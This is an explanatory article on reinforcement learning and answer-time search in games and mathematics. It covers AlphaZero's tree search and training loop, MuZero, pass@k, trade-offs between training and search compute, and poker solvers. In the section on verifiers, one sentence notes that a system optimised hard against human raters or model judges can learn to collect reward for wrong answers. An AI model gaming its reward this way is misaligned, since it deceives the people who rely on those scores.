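# Search at answer time and reinforcement learning in games and mathematics, and whether the method carries over to other domains

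## Learning, search and two meanings of generalisation

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Test-time compute is the computation a system uses on a particular problem while answering it. Several AI systems combine the two. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, and it searches through possible continuations before each move. AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, searches for mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 are language models that write out their working at length before they answer.

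In board games, formal proof and exam questions with known answers, a machine can check whether the result is right. People often confuse two questions: whether the method still works in fields where checking is harder, and whether a system trained in one field gets better at others.

### The terms, on a small board

Noughts and crosses, seen from the side playing crosses, illustrates the basic terms. The *state* is the current board, and an *action* is placing a cross in an empty square. The *reward* is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and is given only when the game ends. A *policy* proposes actions by assigning a probability to each empty square. A *value function* estimates the average final score to expect from a given board.

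Much of the difficulty comes from the delay. Crosses may lose on the last move because of a mistake on the second, and a score of −1 does not show which move was at fault. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes this as the problem of temporal credit assignment. His backgammon program, TD-Gammon, tackled it by learning from the difference between one estimate and the next. In the simplest version of that idea, the learner keeps a table with a value V for every board. Unfinished boards start at 0, and finished ones carry their true score. When play passes from board s to board s′, the learner makes a small correction:

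V(s) ← V(s) + α [V(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is a step size, say 0.1. Suppose crosses win a game that went through board A, then board B, then the winning board. B's value rises from 0 to 0.1. A's stays at 0, because B was still worth 0 when play moved on from A. If the same sequence comes up again, A's value rises to 0.01 and B's to 0.19. Over many games, the effect of the win spreads back to earlier boards. (TD-Gammon speeds this up by also correcting earlier positions directly, with smaller corrections for positions further back.) The policy is to move to the board with the highest value in the table, with an occasional random move so that the learner also tries boards it would otherwise never reach.

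A table works here because nine squares with three possible contents give at most 3⁹ = 19,683 boards. Tesauro estimates that backgammon has more than 10²⁰ states, and *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) gives a figure of 10⁴⁷ for chess. For games of that size, a neural network replaces the table. The network is a function with many adjustable weights, and it produces an estimate even for a board that never came up in training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the AlphaZero network, which takes in a board and outputs both a probability for each move and a single value.

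### Looking ahead

Now take a learner that has had no training at all, and give it this position with crosses to move:

```
O O .
. X .
. . X
```

Every unfinished board in its table is worth 0, so the five empty squares look equally good and the policy gives each a probability of 0.2. But crosses must play the top right corner to stop noughts from completing the top row.

Looking ahead finds the right move without any learning, whereas a guess would find it one time in five. The program tries each of the five moves, then each of the four replies, and assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for crosses. After any move except the top right corner, one of the replies completes the row, so that move scores −1. The corner keeps its estimate of 0, which is the highest score. Looking one move further raises that score to +1, a forced win, because a cross in the corner threatens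 both the right-hand column and a diagonal, and noughts can block only one of them.

The search changed no entry in the table. If the position comes up again, the program has to repeat the search, whereas a learner that had met the position often enough in training could play the corner at once. *Training-time compute* is used to train the table or the network. A lot of it is needed up front, but it helps with every later query, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). *Test-time compute* is used to answer a single query. If extra training takes T units of compute and saves c units of search on each question for the same quality of answer, the total saving equals the extra training compute after T/c questions.

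*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses "test-time scaling" only for methods that leave the model's weights frozen, such as increasing the number of samples, the number of reasoning steps or the depth of search. "Test-time compute" is a broader term that also covers *test-time RL*, where the system updates its weights on a particular problem, or on variants of it, before answering.

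Search alone does not get far in a larger game. Tesauro gives 30 to 40 as the typical number of branches at each turn in chess, so looking four turns ahead means considering about 1.5 million lines of play. Backgammon has 21 possible dice rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so four turns produce about 30 billion lines. A search therefore has to stop long before the end of the game and use the value function to judge the positions it has reached. The policy can also help by suggesting which moves to search first. Learning and search work well together because better estimates make the same amount of search more useful. The results of a search can in turn serve as training targets, and AlphaZero is built around that loop.

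### Checking and finding

The learner and the search both needed a way to tell when a game was finished and score it. A *verifier* is anything that judges whether an output is right. In noughts and crosses, it checks the eight possible winning lines. For a proof in Lean, the verifier is the proof checker. For a computer program it may be a set of tests, and for an essay it may have to be another model.

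*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets out three conditions for a good verifier. Its verdicts must track the truth, running it must take far less computation than producing a candidate answer, and a system trained hard against it must not be able to find ways to collect reward for wrong answers. According to the paper, proof checkers, program execution and game rules meet these conditions, while human raters and model judges fail the third once the system is optimised strongly enough against them. Program execution perhaps needs a qualification, since running a program shows only what it does on the inputs tested.

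The second condition can be met because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. *RLVE* (2025), which builds training tasks for language models, uses Sudoku as an example. A program makes a puzzle by taking a completed grid and blanking out some cells. To check an answer, it confirms that the given numbers are unchanged and that each of the 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes contains every digit once. With 50 cells blank, there are 9⁵⁰ ways to fill them in, roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷. Solvers don't have to try them all, and an ordinary computer solves a newspaper Sudoku quickly, but as the grid gets larger, the work needed to solve it grows much faster than the work needed to check it. The training environment can therefore mark answers to puzzles it cannot solve itself.

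The general question, known as P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists expect that it cannot, but nobody has proved it. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) applies the distinction between solving and checking to language models, treating the policy as a generator of answers and the *reward model* (a trained model that scores outputs) as a verifier. It argues that a rule for scoring answers can be simpler, and so easier to learn, than a policy that produces high-scoring answers.

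Checking an answer is sometimes no easier than producing one. Without reference books, checking a claim that someone was born in a certain town takes much the same knowledge as naming the town. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an evaluation in which the language model Qwen-2 was no better at checking answers to a set of factual questions than at answering them. The paper attributes this to the model having seen those facts often, and does not conclude that checking has no advantage for facts in general.

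Even in noughts and crosses, the rules show at a glance who has won but not whether a given move was the best one. To check that, one has to go through the opponent's possible replies, which is the same work as finding the move. The value function therefore has to estimate how good the move was.

### Many attempts at one problem

The crudest way to spend test-time compute is to try again. Let p be the chance that a model solves a certain problem in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one is correct is

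pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that nearly always fails can look strong if it gets a hundred attempts. With p = 0.02 and k = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is (0.98)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13, so pass@100 is about 0.87. With ten attempts the figure is 0.18, and the model needs 35 for an even chance of at least one success.

Pass@k measures whether at least one of k attempts is correct, so the usefulness of a high score depends on the verifier. With a proof checker, one can check all hundred attempts and keep whichever passes, which makes 0.87 a real success rate. Without any way to check, an average of two of the hundred answers are right, and picking one at random brings the chance of success back to 0.02.

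Two models with the same average score on a single attempt can score very differently when given more attempts. Suppose one model solves every problem with probability 0.02, and another always solves the same 2% of the problems and never solves the others. Both score 2% on a single attempt, but at a hundred attempts the first scores 87% and the second still scores 2%. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) makes the related point that pass@k for a whole benchmark averages a separate curve for each problem, which is why larger values of k can separate models.

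In practice nobody knows p. Suppose a model makes n = 200 attempts and c = 4 succeed. Putting c/n = 0.02 into the formula gives 0.87 again, but that shortcut comes out too low on average. Researchers normally use a formula that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021 in their paper on Codex, a code-writing model, and that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) restates:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts chosen at random include no correct ones. For the same 200 attempts it gives 0.94. *Beyond Pass@k* stresses that the attempts must be separate draws from the model. Running one program on a hundred tests counts as one attempt, and attempts are not independent if the model reads its earlier failures before trying again.

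### Two questions about generalisation

Silver and colleagues used one algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, with the same network architecture and nearly the same settings. They changed the encoding of boards and moves to fit each game and adjusted the amount of random exploration to the number of legal moves. They trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights. This is *method transfer*, in which the same method also works in a new domain when it is rerun with that domain's own reward.

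The trained networks themselves did not carry over. Plaat points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. In *skill transfer*, a model trained by RL in one domain improves in domains it was not trained on. This is more plausible with language models, because the same model can read a geometry problem and a contract. One could train it by RL on mathematics alone and then test whether it writes better programs.

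AlphaZero shows that a method can transfer between domains even when the skill does not. Some of a skill could also carry over to a domain where the method fails. Suppose no one can build a reliable verifier for legal argument, so RL has no sound training signal there. A model trained on mathematics might still argue a case more carefully than it did before that training, because it had picked up a habit of checking each step.

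Method transfer and skill transfer need different experiments. To test method transfer, researchers build a reward for the new domain, train on it, and measure the gain in that domain. To test skill transfer, they train the model only in the old domain and compare its performance on tasks from the new one before and after training. If a model trained on mathematics, programming and science together improves at all three, the result does not show whether skills transferred, since the gain in programming may come entirely from the programming tasks. Method transfer also requires a new verifier and a new training run for every field, while any skill transfer that occurs requires no further training.

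### From backgammon to reasoning models

TD-Gammon, a network from the early 1990s, learned by *self-play*, meaning that it played against itself to generate its experience, and from version 2.0 in 1992 it also used a short search. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, instead combined an enormous search with an evaluation function crafted by hand. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo combined a learned policy and value function with a tree search and beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaZero followed in 2017 and used no human games. Google DeepMind applied the approach to formal proof in July 2024 (*Breakthrough models AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solve advanced reasoning problems in mathematics*, 2024). *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues,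 2025) gives the details and describes AlphaProof as inspired by AlphaZero. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a language model whose results improved both with more RL and with more time spent on each answer (*Learning to reason with LLMs*, 2024). Other companies released reasoning models in 2025 and 2026. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) surveys a new group of systems for proof in Lean that developed alongside these models, including Seed-Prover 1.5, Aristotle and AxiomProver.

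## How AlphaZero learns from its own search

Before each move, AlphaZero runs a search guided by its network's move probabilities and its estimate of the game's result. The search usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities more closely match the search's choices and its estimate more closely matches the actual result. Later searches start from these better guesses, and the cycle repeats.

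### From a board to a move

The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. The current board is the root, and every branch is a move. For each branch the program stores the network's probability for the move (P), the number of times the search has taken it (n), and the average value of the positions it has led to (Q). Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, set out this procedure for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, and AlphaZero kept nearly all of it. One pass through the tree, known as a simulation, has four steps:

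1. Select. Starting at the root, the program takes the branch with the highest score, does the same at the next board, and continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expand. It adds that position to the tree and runs the network on it once. The network's probabilities become the P of each new branch, and n and Q start at 0.
3. Evaluate. The network's value for the new position stands in for the result of the game. If the game is already over there, the program uses the true result.
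4. Back up. The program returns along the path, adds 1 to each n, and includes the new value in each Q. It flips the sign at every other level, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations and then picks a move at random, with probabilities proportional to the visit counts at the root. In matches it plays the most visited move.

The score in the selection step is

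Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where N is the total number of visits to all the moves from that board, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The part after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that the policy likes and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks each time the search tries the move and grows slowly while the search is busy elsewhere.

Suppose that a board has three moves and the search has made 16 visits so far, with c = 1.5:

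| Move | P | n | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The next simulation tries C, the move to which the policy gave the lowest probability. C's only visit so far returned a value of 0.70. If the second visit returns only 0.10, C's average drops to 0.40 and its score to about 0.61, so the search turns to B. If the second visit returns 0.70 again, C's score is about 0.91 and the search returns to C. Because an average can rest on so few visits, the program chooses its move by visit count rather than average value. C has the highest average after 16 visits, but that average rests on a single evaluation, and C's share of the visits is only 1 in 16.

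If the averages stayed at 0.50, 0.55 and 0.70 for all 800 simulations, the visits would settle at about 120 for A, 80 for B and 600 for C, because those counts make all three scores about 0.71. A gets more visits than B despite its lower average because the policy still favours it. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) shows more generally that the visit shares approximate the move probabilities that maximise average value minus a penalty for straying from the starting policy. The penalty matters less as the number of simulations grows, so the search starts close to the policy and increasingly follows the values it has found.

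### What the network learns from the search

Every position from a self-play game becomes a training example with two targets. One is π, the list of visit shares from the search. The other is z, the final result for the player to move, which is +1, 0 or −1. If the network currently outputs probabilities p and value v, then training reduces the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + λ‖θ‖²

The sum runs over the moves, θ stands for the network's weights, and the last term discourages large weights. In the example, π is 0.15 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.75 for C, while the network's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The middle term is therefore 1.92. It would fall to its minimum, 0.73, if the network's probabilities matched the visit shares exactly. With a v of 0.4, the squared error would be 0.36 if the player wins and 1.96 if the player loses.

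Silver and colleagues describe this as a version of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between *policy evaluation*, which estimates how well the current policy does, and *policy improvement*, which uses those estimates to choose better actions. MCTS improves the policy by taking the network's policy and returning a stronger one. Playing whole games with the stronger policy and recording who wins provides the evaluation. The network is then trained to approximate the outcome of 800 simulations in a single pass, and the next search uses the updated network.

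A given search isn't guaranteed to improve on the policy, because it relies on values from the same network. But it uses information that the policy lacked when it first proposed a move. The search computes the exact board after each move it considers, sometimes reaches the end of a game, and combines many evaluations. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues argue that averaging helps because the network's errors tend to cancel out over a large group of positions, whereas a traditional chess search, which assumes best play by both sides, carries the biggest error up to the root. And since the rules determine the game's result, z, a value function that is wrong about a type of position is repeatedly trained on results that contradict it.

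The loop could still get stuck if the policy gave a good move almost no probability, because the search would then hardly ever try it. To prevent this, AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the move probabilities at the root, with a weight of 25%. It also varies its choices over the first 30 moves of each game, which gives the network a wider range of positions to learn from.

### Expert iteration

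Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same idea in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and named it *expert iteration*. A neural network (the apprentice) learns to imitate a tree search (the expert). The network then guides the search, and the cycle repeats. In ordinary imitation learning, the expert stays the same throughout. The first version of their paper appeared after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before it was published.

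They tested the method on Hex, in which two players place stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite sides. One experiment bears on AlphaZero's choice of training target. They trained one network on the single move the search picked and another on the full set of visit shares. The two networks predicted the search's move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the network trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. (A lead of 200 Elo points corresponds to winning about 75% of the time.) When two moves are nearly equally good, their visit shares are similar, so the network is penalized only slightly for confusing them.

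Another experiment measured how much the network helps the search. A search that used the trained policy won 97% of its games against a plain search with the same number of simulations. The network made each simulation take about twice as long, but doubling the plain search's simulations only raised its win rate to 56%.

With both programs using 10,000 simulations per move, the finished program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion with hand-built methods for proving moves inferior. It won 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000. Anthony and colleagues point out that this does not establish it as the best Hex program, because MoHex 2.0, which was roughly 250 Elo stronger than MoHex 1.0, was unavailable for testing, and all their games used a small 9×9 board. They estimate that training AlphaGo Zero took about 100,000 times as much computation as training their program.

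### What each system removed

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained AlphaGo's policy network on 30 million positions from human games on an online Go server, until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. They then improved it by RL in games against earlier versions of itself, making winning moves more likely and losing moves less likely. This stage used 10,000 batches of 128 games and took one day on 50 graphics processors, according to the paper's figures as quoted in *Paper discussion*, a forum thread. The networks played these games without search. AlphaGo used search when it played opponents, but its policy never learned from that search.

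A separate value network learned to predict the winner. Training it on complete human games failed because neighbouring positions differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised outcomes. The team instead trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. During play, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a *rollout*, a quick game played to the end with a simpler policy. Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A version that used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none.

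The policy trained on human moves guided the search better than the RL policy, even though the RL policy won more than 80% of the games between them. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a range of promising moves, while the RL policy concentrated on a single best one. Training on visit shares may avoid that problem because they keep some weight on the alternatives.

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, the handcrafted input features and the rollouts. It merged the two networks into one and put the search inside the training loop. DeepMind (2017) justified doing without human knowledge on the practical grounds that it can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. AlphaZero then turned the Go program into a general one. A Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing the game, so AlphaGo Zero got eight training positions from each one played. AlphaZero dropped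 this technique because it doesn't work for chess, where pawns only move forward. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network also had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best before it could generate training games. AlphaZero dropped this test and always uses the latest network.

The table gives the training scale and match results that Silver and colleagues reported for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. AlphaGo Lee is the version that beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Master had the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and used handcrafted features. Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs for chess and shogi, respectively.

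| Training run | Self-play games | Time | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
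| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero's short training times depended on a lot of hardware. It used 5,000 of Google's TPUs (chips designed for neural networks) to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network, so most of the chips were running searches.

Giving up human games doesn't explain all of the 100–0 result, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In a separate comparison, Silver and colleagues found that a more modern network design added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. In a fairer test, they trained two networks of the same design, one on human games and the other by self-play. The network trained on human games was better at predicting professional moves (54% against 49%), but the self-play program beat it within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaZero's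 win at Go was only against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, not the much stronger 40-day one.

The chess and shogi results are better evidence that the method transfers. Silver and colleagues suggest that it might have worked poorly in these games because pieces can attack across the whole board, some rules depend on where a piece stands, and captured pieces in shogi return to play for the other side. Plaat puts the number of shogi states at 10⁷¹, far more than for chess, and calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing program could be both general and strong.

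AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out the board after each move, list the legal moves, and recognise when a game has ended. MuZero replaces all three uses with a learned model, described by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. The model has three parts. The first turns the observed board into a list of numbers, called the *hidden state*. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third produces a policy and a value from a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a board.

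Training runs the model forward five steps along a real sequence of moves and corrects its predictions of each move's share of the search's visits, the eventual result and any rewards along the way. The hidden state therefore doesn't have to resemble a board, and it can leave out anything about the position that doesn't affect those predictions.

For each board game, MuZero trained for a million steps, with 1,000 TPUs generating games and 16 training the network. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also applied it to 57 Atari video games, where the program sees only the screen. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, MuZero's median score was 2,041%. The best earlier system, R2D2, which learned without planning ahead, had a median of 1,921%. MuZero scored higher than R2D2 in 42 of the games.

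They also tested whether search was responsible for the learning. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, they replaced MuZero's training targets with those of a standard method without search, keeping the network size and amount of training the same. This version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. In another test on the same game, MuZero learned an effective policy with only six simulations per move in training, fewer than the number of possible actions, and did much better with more. One video game is a narrow basis for a general claim, but the results are consistent with the view that search provides better training targets.

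### What the loop requires

The search must predict the result of each move. AlphaZero does this exactly, using the rules of the game. MuZero's results show that a learned model can be enough, at least where the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. MuZero's model cannot represent chance, and Schrittwieser and colleagues say the method does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

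The method also depends on being able to try things again quickly. AlphaZero returns to the same board 800 times to choose a single move, which takes little computation because a computer can copy a board. Its chess training played 44 million games in nine hours, or about 1,360 games per second. MuZero searches inside its own model, so it doesn't have to rewind the real game, but it still needs real games to learn from. Its main Atari runs used 20 billion frames, which is more than ten years of play at normal speed. A variant that reused old experience by searching it again with the latest network needed 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, and had a median score of 731%.

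Each attempt has to end in a clear result. In Go, human players stop when they agree on who controls which area, and the usual scoring rules are not well defined if a game ends before they have settled the boundaries. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained with Tromp–Taylor rules, under which a program can score any final position. AlphaZero counted chess and shogi games as draws if they went on too long.

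The set of moves has to be small enough for visit counts to be informative. AlphaZero's network gives a probability to each of 362 moves in Go, 4,672 in chess and 11,259 in shogi, and the program discards the illegal ones. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so 800 simulations spread evenly would give each about three visits. The network's probabilities make the search workable by directing most of the visits to a few moves. With millions of possible actions, most would get no visits, and the counts would contain little information about them.

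Finally, the system needs an opponent that improves at the same rate. A player who always loses to champions or always beats beginners learns little from the results. In self-play the opponent is always about equally strong, so even two random players produce wins and losses to learn from. A system that trains against only one opponent may learn tricks that work only against that opponent, which is why AlphaGo's policy trained against a pool of its earlier versions. Anthony and colleagues credit the search with reducing this risk, because it considers several replies to each move it recommends.

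Single-player problems have no opponent to set the level of difficulty. Examples are Atari games and the search for faster ways to multiply matrices, which a later DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, took on. Most Atari games make up for the missing opponent by awarding points along the way. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, however, a player must get through a long stretch before scoring. MuZero scored zero in both games, while the human testers averaged 4,753 and 6,464 points, respectively.

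## What search adds in games, and where it fails

A network trained like AlphaZero's can choose a move in a single pass, without search. Comparing its strength when it plays this way with the full system's strength shows how much search adds.

### Playing with the search switched off

Researchers usually give the difference in Elo, a rating scale from chess on which only the gaps between players matter. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

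1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. Equal players score 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%.

Silver and colleagues entered the network from AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run in a tournament without search, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability. Its rating was 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full system with five seconds of search per move. The 2,130-point gap implies odds of about 200,000 to one, which nobody could confirm by direct play, so the figure depends on results against programs of intermediate strength. The network alone was still a strong player, rated only slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, which had a rating of 3,144 with search.

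Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method.

| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

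Search adds 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy network and 566 to Leela's. It adds less to their value networks, 478 and 440 points. A program using a value network chooses a move by evaluating the position after every legal move, which already amounts to a search one move deep.

All these figures leave out part of what search contributes, because the networks learned from searches in the first place.

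### Trading training for search

If both training and search make a program stronger, one can partly replace the other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, the connection game that Anthony and colleagues used. Hex suits this because its board can be any size. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved copies during training and had them play each other, 1,024 games per pair. He set perfect play at zero Elo, using a program that plays perfectly at these board sizes.

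In the range where training still helped, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two games in three. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

Jones also varied the size of the search tree during play on the 9×9 board, from one position to 512. With ten times as much training compute, a player needed only about one-fifteenth as much test-time compute to reach the same strength. He had expected a given improvement to take much less test-time compute than training compute. He explains the result by noting that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

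The mix of training and search that uses the least compute depends on how many moves the program will play. Suppose one program takes 1 million units of compute to train and 15 units of search per move. At Jones's rate, a program trained with 10 million units needs only 1 unit per move to play equally well. The extra training takes 9 million units and saves 14 per move, so the second program uses less compute overall after about 643,000 moves. A hobbyist who plays a few hundred games would therefore use less compute with the first program, while a website with a million users would use less with the second.

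Often the best choice lies between the two programs. Let T be the training compute, s the search compute per move and N the number of moves. At this rate, s is proportional to T^(−1.18), and the total compute is T + Ns. The total is lowest when search over the program's lifetime uses about 85% as much compute as training. For 643,000 moves, that means about 3 million units of training and 4 units of search per move, or about 5.65 million units in total. Either of the original programs would use 10.6 million.

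The exchange stops when the search has shrunk to a single position, and for any one network the benefit of a larger tree eventually levels off. Jones also notes that the smooth curves might be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules. His 9×9 board is small enough for perfect play, and the rate may differ in a game where no program comes close to that.

### Strong chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to play chess with almost no search at answer time. They took positions from 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 score every legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each. The network learned to predict the resulting 15.3 billion scores, and it plays the move with the highest predicted score.

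The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with 400 simulations (95.6%). Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so memorization can't explain the result.

This result still depends on search done before the game, although it is sometimes taken as evidence that strong play doesn't need search. The training scores came from Stockfish, which searches, and a single copy of it would have taken about 24 years to produce them. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the Leela project, describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. Ruoss and colleagues say that such a network is unlikely to do much better than the engine it learned from. In their tournament it rated 2,299,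 against 2,711 for Stockfish at the setting that produced the scores. A later Leela network, BT4, also plays at grandmaster level from its policy alone, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), but it was trained through self-play with tree search, so it too depends on search done before the game.

Stockfish's scores did not distinguish a forced win in three moves from a forced win in five, so the network could switch between winning plans without finishing any of them. It sometimes drew or even lost from overwhelming positions. Ruoss and colleagues addressed this by calling Stockfish whenever the network rated its top five moves above 99%, which means the player did use a little search.

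General language models have done much worse at chess. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 of them on whole games played through a conversation, in which each model had to ask for information and submit legal moves. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, set to low effort, reached an Elo of only 758 against chess engines. Long written reasoning did not make up for the lack of chess training, although part of the difficulty was following the instructions. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how well models from late 2026 play.

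A language model can also write a program that searches. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), these programs combined search with either hand-written rules or a trained policy. They won almost no games against the leading chess and shogi engines, but were much more competitive against a strong program for the card game hearts.

### Why hidden information breaks the search

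AlphaZero's kind of search works in chess and Go, where both players see the whole board, but not in poker, where some cards are hidden. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double if either player chooses scissors. Player 1 chooses secretly before player 2 does. The best strategy for both is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%.

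Suppose player 1 looks one move ahead and assumes that player 2 will use that strategy. Rock wins 2 points from scissors 20% of the time and loses 1 point to paper 40% of the time, which averages zero. Paper and scissors also average zero. The search therefore finds three equally good moves, and their values don't show how often to play each one. It might choose rock every time. An opponent who noticed would switch to paper, and rock would then be worth −1.

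The value of a move thus depends on how often the player would make it. A big bet in poker earns more if the opponent knows it is sometimes a bluff. The usual goal in such games is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss and the rules favour neither side, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average. *Exploitability* is how much more the best possible opponent could win against a given strategy than against an equilibrium strategy.

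Libratus, which beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, did not have to value unfinished hands. As Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, it first computed a "blueprint" strategy for a simplified version of the game. Once a hand was far enough along, it solved the rest in finer detail, all the way to the end. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) adds that solving to the end took too much computation in the first half of the game, where Libratus looked up its moves in a precomputed table.

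Even a search to the end of the hand can fail if the program treats the rest of the hand as a separate game. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) points out that the best strategy for the rest of the hand may depend on what the players would have done in situations that never arose. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) describes a standard safeguard, in which the program lets a simulated opponent choose at the start of the smaller game either to play on or to take a fixed payoff, equal to the most the opponent could have won against the blueprint. If a new strategy lets the opponent win more than that with some hand, the opponent plays on with that hand, and the loss counts against the strategy in the program's calculation. An exact solution to this modified game is never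 more exploitable than the blueprint.

Pluribus played against five opponents at once, so searching to the end of each hand would have taken too much computation. Brown and Sandholm (2019) instead stopped the search early and let every player choose among four ways of playing the rest: the blueprint, or versions of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. A lopsided strategy then scores poorly in the search, because opponents can choose the continuation that exploits it. Computing the blueprint took eight days on one server, at an estimated cost of $144. In 10,000 hands against professionals, Pluribus won an average of about $480 per 100 hands, according to Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*.

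Unlike AlphaZero, neither program used its search to train a network. ReBeL, built by Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, does. They explain their approach with a simple card game in which each player holds one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, the players can't see even their own cards, but a referee can. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to take each action with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the card the player actually holds. Everyone can then work out the probability that each player holds each card. The two versions are strategically the same, but in the second neither player has information the other lacks. A position now consists of the public actions and 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold.

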